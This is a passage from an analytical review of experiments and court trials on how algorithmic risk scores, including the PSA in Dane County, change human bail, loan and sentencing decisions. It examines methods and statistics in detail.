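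In the loan simulation, better risk estimates alone cut refusals from 22.2% to 14.9% and raised the accuracy of decisions from 70.8% to 75.6%. Adding the change in how participants weighed risk eliminated the whole benefit, raising refusals to 23.2%, 8.3 percentage points higher than with better estimates alone, and lowering accuracy to 70.7%.

The bail simulation gave almost the opposite result. Better estimates alone made no significant difference to detention or accuracy. The changed weighing raised accuracy from 57.7% to 60.4% and lowered detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants. Because detention fell more for white defendants, the gap between the two groups grew from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Green and Chen write in their abstract that the changes in weighing counteracted the benefits of better prediction. That describes the loan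 result well, but it fits the bail result less well because the changed weighing improved accuracy and reduced detention for both groups.

The regression for bail helps explain how both things could happen. With the score, average perceived risk was 40.7% for Black defendants and 35.7% for white defendants, both below the 42% at which the curves cross. The new weighing lowers the chance of detention by only about one percentage point at 40.7%, compared with about four at 35.7%. A group whose average perceived risk was above 42% would probably have seen more detention, so the fall for both groups depends on who was in the sample.

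Factors other than greater sensitivity to perceived risk may also have contributed to the simulated 1.9-point increase in the gap. The simulation used a decision model in which race, gender, age, charge and criminal history could all have different effects once people saw the score. If people who saw the score treated Black defendants differently at the same perceived risk, the simulation would include that in the changed weighing too. Green and Chen don't report how much of the increase came from each source.

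The published figures for the gap in the actual decisions are inconsistent. Green and Chen report that it rose from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points. They also report that the detention rate fell from 47.7% to 45.5% for Black defendants and from 38.7% to 35.9% for white defendants, which implies a rise from 9.0 to 9.6 points. The appendix does not explain the mismatch. One calculation may average over defendants and the other over individual decisions, but that is a guess. The gap widened in both sets of figures, by 1.6 points in the first and 0.6 in the second.

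The experiment did not involve sentencing, and participants who saw the score detained Black defendants less often than participants who did not. Press coverage could easily mislead readers on both points. GovTech's *Risk Assessment Algorithms Can Unfairly Impact Court Decisions* reported that the shift made "sentencing" more unequal, with harsher decisions for Black defendants than for white ones. The article also opens with a warning about judges' priorities, although it later explains that the participants were lay people.

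### What participants thought they were doing

After finishing, deciders divided 100 points among four aims according to how much a judge or loan official should value each. In the bail setting, those who had seen the score gave an average of 29.9 points to incapacitation (preventing crime by keeping someone in jail) and 26.7 to freedom. Those who had not seen it gave 30.9 and 25.8. None of the differences in either setting was statistically significant. On another question, deciders who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

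Green and Chen conclude that participants did not seem to recognise that the score had affected how they considered risk. If so, a court could not detect such a change by asking its judges. But one would expect the same answers if participants had not changed how they weighed risk and were describing themselves correctly. The answers are evidence against participants having consciously adopted a new policy, but they may have followed one without noticing.

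### Less scattered estimates

The bail coefficients are one reason for doubt. The slope became 1.45 times as large and the intercept 1.42 times as large. Because the two grew by almost the same factor, the perceived risk at which participants were equally likely to detain or release a defendant fell only from about 46% to about 45%. Participants appear to have kept nearly the same threshold for detention and applied it more consistently.

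That could happen if the score merely made people agree more about each defendant's risk. Suppose that everyone detains defendants whose risk they put above 45%, and that estimates for one defendant follow a bell curve with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 22 points. About 75% of people will then detain the defendant. If the score reduces the standard deviation to 15 points, about 84% will. For a defendant with an average estimate of 30%, the same change reduces the detention rate from about 25% to 16%. A regression that uses the average estimates will show greater sensitivity to risk, even though no one's threshold has moved.

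Green and Chen do not test this explanation, although they could use their data to compare how widely predictors' estimates varied with and without the score. They publish only a combined figure, an average standard deviation of about 22 points. To account for the full change in the bail coefficients, the individual variation behind people's decisions would have to shrink by roughly 30%. That is a large reduction, but a printed percentage gives everyone the same number to start from.

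Green and Chen do answer a related objection, that the score made people more confident in their estimates and therefore more willing to act on them. Their main reply is that greater confidence cannot explain the loan results, because someone who becomes more certain that an applicant poses no risk should not become twice as likely to refuse the loan. They also asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 7 and found that the score had no significant effect on it. Even if confidence did explain the bail result, they argue, perceived risk would still have become a stronger influence on who goes to jail.

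These replies are weaker against the idea of reduced scatter. The two settings already differ in their results, so they may differ in their causes. People can also come to agree without any of them feeling more confident. The last reply is correct that more uniform estimates would make detention depend more closely on average perceived risk. But judges who apply an unchanged threshold to those estimates are doing what supporters of risk scores hope for, so it would be odd to call that an unauthorised change in bail policy.

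Reduced scatter cannot explain the loan result in the same way. The perceived risk at which participants were equally likely to refuse or approve a loan fell from about 69% to about 52%, so either their threshold moved or the analysis misestimated the risk they perceived.

### Paid predictors and unpaid deciders

The analysis could have assigned the wrong perceived risk if predictors followed the score more closely than deciders did. Predictors had a financial reason to follow it because they earned more for accurate answers, while deciders received the same $3 whatever they chose. Deciders also never had to put a number on anyone's risk, so they had no number of their own to reconcile with the printed one.

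If deciders had ignored the loan score completely, their refusal rate would have stayed about the same, as it did. But the analysis would have paired those unchanged decisions with the predictors' much lower risk estimates, which would have looked like a large increase in risk aversion. The regression closely fits this case. For an applicant at the average perceived risk, it gives a refusal rate of about 14% in both conditions, although that average was 38.5% without the score and 24.3% with it.

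Green and Chen find it plausible that the score influenced predictors more than deciders, though they do not connect this possibility with the bonus. But they argue that a weaker effect on deciders would not explain why almost half of the applicants whose perceived risk fell were refused more often by deciders who saw the score. For that to happen, they write, the score would have to lower predictors' estimates while raising deciders' estimates for the same people.

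This reply does not account for chance. About 41 deciders in each condition judged each applicant. With a true refusal rate of 22% in both conditions, the two observed rates for an applicant would typically differ by several percentage points, in either direction. Green and Chen found more refusals for nearly half of the applicants, and chance alone would have produced that result if deciders had ignored the score.

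Deciders still took some account of the score. Refusals fell more, or rose less, for applicants whose perceived risk had fallen further, and this relationship was too strong to be chance. The true effect on deciders' estimates was probably between nothing and the full 14-point drop. Suppose it was half, so that deciders put the average applicant's risk at about 31%. With the old weighing, the regression would predict a refusal rate of about 9% for that applicant, compared with 6% at the predictors' average of 24%. The actual rate was about 14%. The part that the estimates cannot explain would therefore shrink from between seven and eight percentage points to between four and five. That would still be an appreciable change in weighing, but its size depends on deciders' own risk estimates, which nobody measured.

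Lay people's percentages may also be a poor guide to how risky they think an applicant is. Predictors without the score put the average applicant's chance of default at 38.5%, yet deciders without it approved almost 78% of applicants. The deciders may have been willing to accept that much risk, but many people have little feel for what 38% means, and the predictors may have used it as a rough way of saying "probably fine". The score could have taught predictors to use lower numbers for the same impression. Deciders with the same impression of an applicant would then make the same decision with or without the score, and the analysis would again show a change in how they weighed risk.

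The bail result is open to the same doubt. Predictors who saw the score gave less weight to earlier missed court dates, which had been the strongest influence on their estimates. If deciders still treated missed court dates as seriously as before, the same difference in detention rates would correspond to a smaller difference in perceived risk, and the slope would look steeper. A researcher could check this by asking deciders to estimate the risk of a few more defendants after their last decision, when the question could no longer affect their choices.

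### Other readings of the score

Green and Chen reject two other explanations. The first is that the score only added random variation to people's decisions. This does not fit the significant fall in detention in the bail results, or the link in both settings between changes in perceived risk and changes in decisions. The second is that the score changed people's opinion of something besides risk, such as how much good a loan would do. Green and Chen see little reason why a default estimate would affect that opinion so much. They add that the practical consequences would be similar even then, since the score would still be influencing decisions in a way nobody had intended.

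A more serious rival explanation is that participants treated the score as advice. A participant who sees "70%" may feel expected to choose detention, even though the scores in the experiment came without a recommendation. Kelly Roberts Freeman of the National Center for State Courts, a research and support organisation for the courts, described risk tools in similar terms, telling GovTech that they only provide information and do not tell judges what to do with it. McLaughlin and Spiess, who cite the experiment as closely related to their own work, model the recommendations that a score can imply. In one version, the extra loss from a mistaken release grows in proportion to the printed risk, and the extra loss from a mistaken detention grows as that risk falls.

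In the earlier example, a mistaken release carries a loss of 100 and a mistaken detention a loss of 40, so the threshold for detention without a score is about 29%. If a printed risk can add at most 30 to either loss, a printed risk of 20% adds 6 to the loss from a mistaken release and 24 to the loss from a mistaken detention, which raises the threshold to about 38%. A printed risk of 90% adds 27 and 3 respectively, which lowers the threshold to about 25%. People would therefore become more lenient towards defendants with low scores and harsher towards those with high scores, as they did in the bail setting.

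The loan results fit this account less well. Most applicants had a low risk of default, so the score should have encouraged approval. The account could explain the rise in refusals only if participants regarded even a modest chance of default as a reason to refuse. Green and Chen's regression cannot show whether the account is right, because it includes perceived risk but not the printed score. If participants more often detained the higher-scoring of two defendants they perceived as equally risky, that would be evidence that they were responding to the score as advice.

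### Whether the decisions became worse

Even a clear change in weighing would not show that people had made worse decisions. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best answer. That information includes a scoring rule, which sets how much each kind of mistake counts against them. Without one, participants have to guess what the researchers want, and their guesses will differ. Hullman and colleagues found that only 10 of 39 studies that drew conclusions about human shortcomings in AI-assisted decisions gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

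Hullman and colleagues did not review the 2021 experiment, but their criticism bears on it. The accuracy bonus gave predictors a clear scoring rule, but deciders had none. Green and Chen told deciders which aims to consider and let them decide how much each one mattered, so there was no correct rate of detention or refusal to judge them against. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment of this kind can still show that a decision aid changed people's choices. They also accept studies that set out to describe the values people bring to a task.

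Green and Chen could hardly have given participants a scoring rule without spoiling the experiment. Telling them, for example, that a mistaken release was two and a half times as bad as a mistaken detention would have done the weighing for them. The lack of a rule is a good reason to distrust the "accuracy" figures as a measure of how good the decisions were. It doesn't justify dismissing the study, because the central claim is that the balance between aims shifted without anyone choosing to shift it, which would be concerning even if the new balance happened to be better.

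### Repeatability and lay participants

Green and Chen repeated a smaller version of the experiment to check whether the pandemic had affected people's behaviour. They had run a trial in December 2019 with 240 participants and 100 defendants, and in May 2020 they presented the same defendants to 250 participants. The average risk estimates for the defendants had a correlation of 0.94 across the two trials, and the detention rates had a correlation of 0.97. The relationship between perceived risk, the score and detention did not differ significantly between the trials. The results are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in one sample. But both trials used the same method of assigning perceived risk to deciders, so any error in that method would have affected both. No outside team appears to have repeated the full design, including the separate groups of predictors and deciders.

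The participants were also lay people, not judges. Green and Chen call this the main limitation of their work and expect professional identity and training to affect how judges respond to a score. They still think that experiments with lay people can reveal problems worth looking for in court. In research they cite, judges show many of the same biases as lay people, and financial professionals are in some cases more susceptible to loss aversion than lay people are. Shared biases make a similar response from judges plausible, though they give little indication of its size. The participants assessed 30 strangers in a session of about 19 minutes, and their choices could not put anyone in jail or bring the press coverage a judge may face for releasing the wrong person.

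## Other simulated cases, with lay people, law students and judges

Other researchers have given people invented or anonymised cases, with and without a risk score. Most of the experiments with lay people asked only for predictions, so they show how a score changes perceived risk but not how people weigh that risk against liberty. Law students and judges have made simulated decisions, but mainly about sentencing, which has aims that bail lacks. These experiments provide much more evidence about whether people follow scores than about whether scores change their reasons.

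### Predictions about Black and white defendants

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) measured only predictions. In June 2018, 554 people on Mechanical Turk estimated the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. Each participant rated 25 people from a pool of 500 real defendants, all of whom judges had released. Some participants saw only the defendant's profile, while others also saw a risk score. Green and Chen had built the score from court records that they used again in 2021.

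The score improved participants' predictions. On the scale that Green and Chen used again in 2021, where 1 is perfect, participants averaged 0.786 with the score and 0.756 without it. The score alone would have averaged 0.807, and fewer than a quarter of the people who saw it outperformed it on the same cases. If a risk above 50% counts as a prediction of misconduct, participants without the score wrongly predicted misconduct for 17.7% of the defendants who behaved well, compared with 14.8% for participants with the score and 10.1% for the score alone.

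Someone who answered 30% for every defendant would have scored about as well as the participants who had help. In the records behind the experiment, 29.8% of released defendants missed court or were arrested again. If the rate was similar among the 500, that person's average score would have been about 0.79.

The paper's title refers to a difference in how participants used the score for Black and white defendants. For each defendant, Green and Chen calculated

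influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) / (score − average estimate without it).

If people without the score estimate a defendant's risk at 30%, the score is 50%, and people who see it estimate 40%, the score's influence is 10/20, or 0.5. The average influence was 0.61, so participants relied more on the score than on their own judgment. When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants.

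The difference is small in percentage points. Where the score was higher than the unaided estimate, it raised estimates by an average of 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, and this 1.2-point gap could be due to chance. The gap was statistically significant when Green and Chen counted every prediction separately, but each participant made 25 predictions, and treating them as independent can make a result look more certain than it is.

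Green and Chen also found that participants went above the score in 30.0% of predictions about Black defendants and 22.0% of those about white defendants, and below it in 29.2% and 37.2%. This comparison includes only people who saw the score, so it can't show whether the score widened or narrowed the racial gap. Race had no significant link with these departures once the analysis accounted for facts such as prior convictions and missed court dates. Participants seem to have counted a criminal record twice, once through the score and again through their own judgment of the record. Judges who did this would overestimate the risk of anyone with a long record, and in this sample Black defendants had longer records on average.

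Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, looked for the same racial difference among 531 lay people and did not find it. Their cases and procedure differed, so their finding doesn't refute the earlier result, but it is a reason not to assume judges would behave the same way.

Participants in the 2019 experiment were bad at judging both their own accuracy and the score's. Those who expressed more confidence predicted slightly worse, and people who happened to get 25 cases on which the score did well did not rate it as more accurate than people who got cases on which it did worse. This counts against the common argument that an official with the final say will know when to rely on a tool. But participants could tell roughly how much the score had influenced them, unlike the people making decisions in the 2021 experiment,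 who did not report any shift in their aims. People may notice more easily when a score changes their estimate than when it changes how much weight they give that estimate.

### Large and small effects from the same advice

Participants in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) seem to have given a computer program's predictions little weight, whereas an influence of 0.61 suggests that people take scores seriously. In the first study, 103 Americans, about three-quarters of whom had served on a jury, read descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida. They predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, saw the program's yes-or-no prediction, and could then change their answer. They changed only 390 of 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, still below the program's 68%.

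The 7.6% understates the effect of the advice. Participants had already agreed with the program's advice in 3,692 cases, which left 1,458 in which it could have changed their minds. They switched to the program's answer in 340 of those, or 23%.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also report that advice had a stronger effect when the program predicted no further crime. Two-thirds of the changes were in the lenient direction, but participants started out more pessimistic than the program. Before seeing the advice, they disagreed with 1,149 lenient predictions and only 309 harsh ones. Afterwards, they disagreed with 939 lenient predictions, a fall of 18%, and 229 harsh ones, a fall of 26%. Among people who disagreed with the program, harsh advice was therefore at least as persuasive as lenient advice. In a court whose judges were already more lenient than its tool, most of the changes could be toward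 harsher predictions.

In further studies, the researchers either told participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended or paid them for correct answers. Neither change made participants more likely to follow the advice, although each version had only 20 participants and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Paying participants to follow the advice did make them more likely to follow it, and their situation was then closer to that of a judge whose court tracks overrides.

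Participants made predictions, not bail decisions, despite the paper's subtitle, *An Experiment on Bailing and Jailing*. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose predictions because lay people's different attitudes to crime and jail would have affected their decisions. This was sensible for a study of accuracy, but it removed the weighing of risk that the 2021 experiment was designed to measure. They also preferred lay people to judges, partly because judges differ in experience and local norms. That argument is less convincing, since random assignment would spread those differences across groups of judges too, if enough took part.

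Fogliato and colleagues show how much the apparent influence of a score depends on the question participants are asked. For each of 40 people whom Pennsylvania courts had sentenced, participants estimated the likelihood of an arrest within three years of release and said whether they thought one had happened. They saw a score, as a percentage, for the last 26 cases. In 25 of those cases, about half of the participants answered before seeing the score and then revised their answers.

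On average, these participants moved their percentage estimates 37% of the way towards the score. But they changed only 10.2% of their yes-or-no answers, and the share of those answers that matched what the score implied rose only from 61.7% to 65.4%. The same people therefore look strongly influenced by the score when they give percentages and barely influenced when they answer yes or no. Question format could also explain much of the contrast between the two 2019 experiments, since Green and Chen asked for percentages and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked for yes or no.

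Risk scores can change people's estimates more than their yes-or-no answers, partly because an estimate can move without crossing the point at which the answer changes. Someone who lowers an estimate from 80% to 65% after seeing a score will usually still answer yes. A bail decision is also a choice between a few options, so a score could change a judge's estimates a lot while changing few orders. The orders that changed would be for defendants near the judge's threshold.

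Fogliato and colleagues also tested whether people anchor on a score when they see it before forming a view. Participants who saw the score at once ended up 16.1 points away from it on average, compared with 13.3 points for those who had first committed to an estimate. Anchoring would have had the opposite effect. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that participants wanted to show some independence, and that those who had already given their own answer felt freer to accept the score. A judge who wants to show independence might react in a similar way, but the participants, unlike a judge, had no job to justify.

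### Percentages and the answers people give

Another result from Pennsylvania bears on the central claim of the 2021 experiment. Participants earned more for correct answers, so they should have predicted an arrest whenever they put its chance above 50%, and only then. But when they had put the chance below 50%, they still predicted an arrest 26% of the time. Only about a third of participants always followed this rule, and most did not use any fixed threshold.

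This is a problem for any analysis that assumes people act on the percentages they state. Fogliato and colleagues offer several explanations, including poor numeracy, carelessness, and a feeling that one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Someone who feels that failing to predict a crime is worse than wrongly predicting one is already weighing harms, even though the task is only to make a forecast. Participants may find it hard to keep to the distinction between predicting and deciding that Green and Chen drew in 2021.

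In the same data, each person gave both a percentage and an answer, so the two could be compared directly. The 2021 experiment had to assign one group's estimates to another. Fogliato and colleagues found very similar patterns with and without the score, and concluded that it had no substantial effect on how people turned percentages into answers. In the 2021 bail task, by contrast, detention rose more steeply with perceived risk when people saw the score.

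The score may have changed how people weighed liberty against risk, which a forecasting task would not reveal. Or the steeper link may have come from assigning predictors' estimates to deciders, a step the Pennsylvania experiment did not require. The two results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Law students and the length of a sentence

Judges' real sentences can depart far from predictions of rearrest. Among people in the Pennsylvania records charged with a drug offence, judges incarcerated 68% of those with a felony charge and 21% of those with a misdemeanor charge, although the two groups had almost the same rearrest rates (47% and 45%). The judges were responding to the seriousness of the crime, as Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines instruct them to, and seriousness had little to do with the risk of another arrest.

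At sentencing, a judge may punish someone because the crime deserves it, but a bail judge may not, because the defendant is still presumed innocent. Participants in a sentencing experiment may therefore weigh a risk score against considerations, such as blame, that should not affect a bail decision.

Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, objected to risk scores that draw on gender, age, marital status, education and employment as well as criminal history. Reformers hoped such scores would reduce imprisonment by identifying low-risk offenders, but Starr thought they were mistaken. She also ran a sentencing experiment with 83 law students. When the students saw a score, they gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one.

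Starr's experiment measured decisions, and its result fits the worry that scores make people care more about risk. But Starr did not measure perceived risk, so the score may have changed only the students' estimates of risk, as Green and Chen point out in their 2021 paper.

### Judges and a poor defendant

In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges with sentencing experience a description of a man convicted of a drug offence and asked each judge to choose probation, jail or prison. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was relatively poor or relatively well off, and whether the file included a risk assessment.

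Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, which quotes the study at length, gives the chances of incarceration:

| Risk assessment | Poorer defendant | Better-off defendant | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the file | 45.8% | 59.5% | 53% |
| In the file | 61.2% | 44.4% | 53% |

The poorer man was 13.7 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than the better-off man without the assessment, but 16.8 points more likely with it. The averages with and without the assessment are almost identical, so a researcher who ignored the defendant's circumstances would have concluded that it made no difference.

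Skeem and colleagues think the assessment changed how the judges interpreted poverty. The poorer man was a casual construction worker who had dropped out of high school, and the better-off man was a computer technician with a degree. A judge thinking about blame might see hardship as a partial excuse for the poorer man's crime. A judge thinking about risk might see the same hardship as a sign that he would offend again. If the assessment moved judges' attention from blame to risk, his poverty would start to count against him.

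That would be a change in how judges weigh the aims of sentencing. But the researchers also suggest that stereotypes may have led judges to take the same score as a sign of higher risk in the poorer man. In that case the assessment changed the judges' estimates of risk, perhaps unfairly, but may not have changed how much weight they gave it. The experiment compared only the sentences judges gave, so it cannot separate the two explanations. One could test them by asking other judges to estimate each man's risk.

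The size of the effect is also uncertain. If the judges were divided evenly, only about 85 read each version. The swing of about 30 points would then have a margin of error of roughly 21 points in either direction, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true swing could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 50 points. The researchers had tentatively expected the assessment to affect both men alike, and they tested only one kind of case, so the result needs repeating before anyone bases policy on it.

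Skeem and colleagues chose a case in which either probation or incarceration was a reasonable sentence, because a defendant's circumstances are most likely to sway a judge in such a case. They warn that the result may not hold for other crimes or for low-risk defendants. They also warn that the effect is probably weaker in court, where judges have fuller files and meet the people involved.

The explanation based on blame fits bail poorly, because nobody has proved the alleged crime and a bail judge should not be treating poverty as an excuse for it. The explanation based on stereotypes fits better, because a bail judge also has to decide what a score means for the particular person. The PSA does not use employment or education, but a judge may still learn about both from a lawyer or a police statement.

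### Ways of measuring what judges weigh

In *What's risk got to do with it*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues designed an experiment to collect both estimates of the chance of reoffending and decisions on confinement from judges and probation officers in juvenile cases. The hypothetical cases varied the young person's risk level and race. The researchers expected a label such as "high risk" to affect the decisions by changing the estimates.

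This design tests reasoning more directly than the sentencing experiments do, because researchers can check whether a label affects decisions to confine even among people who gave the same estimate. But asking for the estimate may itself draw attention to risk, and juvenile courts have their own aims, so even a clear result would not apply directly to adult bail.

Another method infers what matters to judges from a long series of their decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton on simulated bail decisions, in which a simple two-factor rule best described the choices of 75.5% of participants. Under this kind of rule, one fact can decide the case even if the others point strongly the other way. Dhami later found the same pattern in the records of two British courts.

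A judge who decides like this departs from the threshold model, in which judges multiply a probability by a harm. A score might replace one of the two facts. That could improve decisions if the score predicted better than the fact it replaced, but it could also displace the only fact in the defendant's favour. Running the same kind of experiment with and without a score would show which facts stopped mattering, but not whether a judge dropped a fact because the score already covered it or because it no longer seemed important.

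### What simulated cases leave out

With simulated cases, researchers can show many people the same defendant's case and decide at random who sees a score, which they usually can't do with court records. But the simulations simplify almost everything else, and the choice of defendants is limited. Green and Chen used only defendants whom judges had released, which left out those who had seemed too dangerous to release, and for whom a score might matter most.

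The files are also much tidier than real ones. Participants usually read a few facts, mostly relevant to risk, in the same order each time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges must also handle police reports, victims' statements and irrelevant details, which can distract them. The tidier files make unaided lay people look more consistent than unaided judges probably are, and may understate how much a score could help. But a score also stands out more among six other facts than in a thick file.

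*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) puts real pretrial hearings at two to five minutes. That is short, but still far longer than the Pennsylvania participants took, who finished half of their assessments in about ten seconds. Short hearings might push judges towards a ready-made score, as time pressure tends to do, but they also leave time for someone to dispute it.

In most of these experiments, no lawyers argued the case. In court, lawyers can point to facts that a score ignores, and they can also influence judges in ways that have little to do with risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges claimed to consider many factors in setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If that is still true in some courts, a score may mainly affect what the prosecutor asks for, which an experiment with a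 single reader cannot detect.

Blame is harder to simulate. A participant who releases the wrong person loses a few cents at most, and a judge who answers an anonymous survey risks nothing. Neither will have to answer for the decision to a victim's family, a newspaper or voters. Theories that a recommendation protects judges from criticism or exposes them to it depend on these pressures, so simulated cases could miss most of the effect. Participants whom Grgić-Hlača and colleagues paid to follow advice followed it more, which suggests that the consequences of disagreeing can matter even when better information about the tool does not.

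## Randomised trials in courts in Wisconsin and Utah

In Dane County, Wisconsin, and in four Utah counties, researchers chose at random which defendants' Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the judge would see. These were real judges, who could send someone to jail or face blame for a bad release. In both places, seeing the scores made judges agree with the PSA's recommendations more often, by about six percentage points. In Dane County, they released some defendants more often and set cash bail more often for others, much as in Green and Chen's bail task. In Utah, they released more people, with no sign of becoming harsher towards the rest. Neither trial recorded how risky the judges thought each defendant was, so either better estimates of risk or a change in how judges weighed it could explain the results.

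### How Dane County hid the score in half of its cases

People arrested in Dane County go before a court commissioner, whom most of the research papers call the judge. The commissioner chooses between cash bail and release on own recognizance (ROR), which the county calls a signature bond.

The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran the trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. A clerk numbered the cases as they came in, and nobody else knew which number was next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group. Staff calculated the PSA for every defendant but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation from the county's decision-making framework (DMF), and the defendant's age and criminal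 history. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final summary, reports that the lawyers on both sides also received the printout, so some of the effect may have come through them. A prosecutor who sees a low score might ask for less bail, and the judge might agree.

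Imai, Jiang and colleagues call the Wisconsin trial the first randomised trial in a real court of how risk scores affect judges' decisions, although experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier. They analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial, and used only each person's first arrest.

### Opposite shifts behind an unchanged average

On average, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) seemed to have no effect on how often judges released defendants on their own recognisance. They released 705 of the 943 defendants whose scores they did not see and 705 of the 948 whose scores they did see, or about three-quarters of each group.

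The results change when the cases are divided by the DMF's recommendation, using the counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). When the DMF recommended ROR, judges set cash bail for 89 of 599 defendants (15%) without the printout and 70 of 613 (11%) with it. When it recommended cash bail, judges set it for 149 of 344 (43%) without the printout and 173 of 335 (52%) with it. The gap in cash bail between the two groups of cases grew from about 28 to 40 percentage points. This 12-point increase has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although the fall from 15% to 11% on its own could be.

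Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when they had not seen it and in 76% when they had. Seeing it reduced disagreement by about a fifth, from 30% to 24% of cases.

PBS Wisconsin reported on a case in which a commissioner described the choice between cash bail and ROR as a "close call". The defendant faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before. The PSA's recommendation was ROR without conditions, and the commissioner followed it. The threshold model would predict this, since advice should matter most in close cases.

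Imai, Jiang and colleagues also found hints that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men it classed as risky, although the tool does not take sex into account. The share of women granted ROR rose from 79% to 84%, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. The data included only 400 women, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

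### Counting wrong decisions

Judges can follow a tool more closely without making better decisions. In the published version of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) count two kinds of wrong decision. One is ROR for a person who is then arrested again. The other is cash bail for a person who would have had no new arrest on ROR. If *ℓ* is the cost of the second mistake relative to the first, the average cost per defendant is

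share released on ROR and arrested again + *ℓ* × share given needless cash bail.

The second share can't be measured directly because of the selective labels problem, since nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved on ROR. But the trial can show how much the PSA changed that share. Because of random assignment, both groups should contain the same proportion of people who would stay out of trouble on ROR, and each of these people receives either ROR or cash bail. If the proportion who receive ROR and stay out of trouble is higher in the PSA group, the proportion given cash bail needlessly must be lower by the same amount.

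The table gives rough rates per 1,000 defendants, calculated from counts that Imai, Jiang and colleagues published using a slightly earlier version of the data.

| Result per 1,000 defendants | Without PSA | With PSA |
|---|---|---|
| ROR, then a new arrest | 224 | 213 |
| ROR, no new arrest | 524 | 531 |

Per 1,000 decisions, about 11 fewer releases ended in a new arrest with the PSA. There were also 7 more successful releases, which implies 7 fewer needless cash bails. If both mistakes count equally, that makes about 17 fewer wrong decisions (the figures are rounded). But the margin of error is about 73, so the true effect could be a worthwhile improvement or a modest worsening. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who adjust for defendants' characteristics, also find no significant change and describe their estimates as relatively precise.

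"Wrong" has a narrow meaning here, as "accurate" did in Green and Chen's experiment. A judge who knowingly accepts a 30% risk for the sake of a defendant's liberty will be counted as wrong in 30% of such cases. Whether a decision counts as wrong also depends on how long researchers follow the defendant. The man in the PBS Wisconsin report came to court two months after his release, which made the commissioner's decision look right, but he failed to return as promised a little over two months later.

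Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked what would have happened if the county had followed every recommendation. The DMF recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while judges set it for about 25%. Because of selective labels, the comparison can only produce a range, but the PSA alone would clearly have led to more needless cash bail. Judges did better if a needless cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio the results were inconclusive, and they found no ratio between 0.01 and 100 at which the PSA alone did better. Llama 3, a large language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judges.

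Dane County's own DMF determined which PSA scores led to a recommendation of cash bail, so the recommendations there don't show that the PSA is harsh in general.

### No change in crime, attendance or time in jail

Dane County ended randomisation before the trial's results were available. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020.

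The final results, from January 2024, confirm that judges moved towards the recommendations, whether lenient or strict, by modest but statistically significant amounts. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, the second highest, 45% got ROR when the judge saw the PSA and 58% when the judge did not. Most of the difference was in cash bail of $500 or less, which judges set for 30% of these defendants with the PSA and 19% without it. Bail amounts also rose for defendants with the highest scores.

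The PSA had no detectable effect on case outcomes. At least one new arrest occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the PSA did not distinguish well between defendants in Dane County, where people with high risk scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. This evidence covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail, so it may understate the tool's accuracy if judges kept the riskiest high scorers in jail. The second is that bail decisions rarely change defendants' behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on ROR but not under a stricter decision such as low cash bail.

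If the second explanation is right, crime and attendance figures are a poor guide to how judges reason. A judge could become much more or much less cautious and the figures would hardly change. The number of days defendants spend in jail should be more sensitive to such a shift, but an increase for high scorers may have offset a decrease for low scorers.

Supporters of the tool expect scores to change decisions because they carry good information. In Dane County, judges became 13 percentage points less likely to grant release on recognizance at a score of 5, even though the scores may have carried little information about local defendants. This doesn't prove that judges weighed risk differently, since they may have believed the score and raised their estimates. But a change in decisions isn't evidence that those estimates improved.

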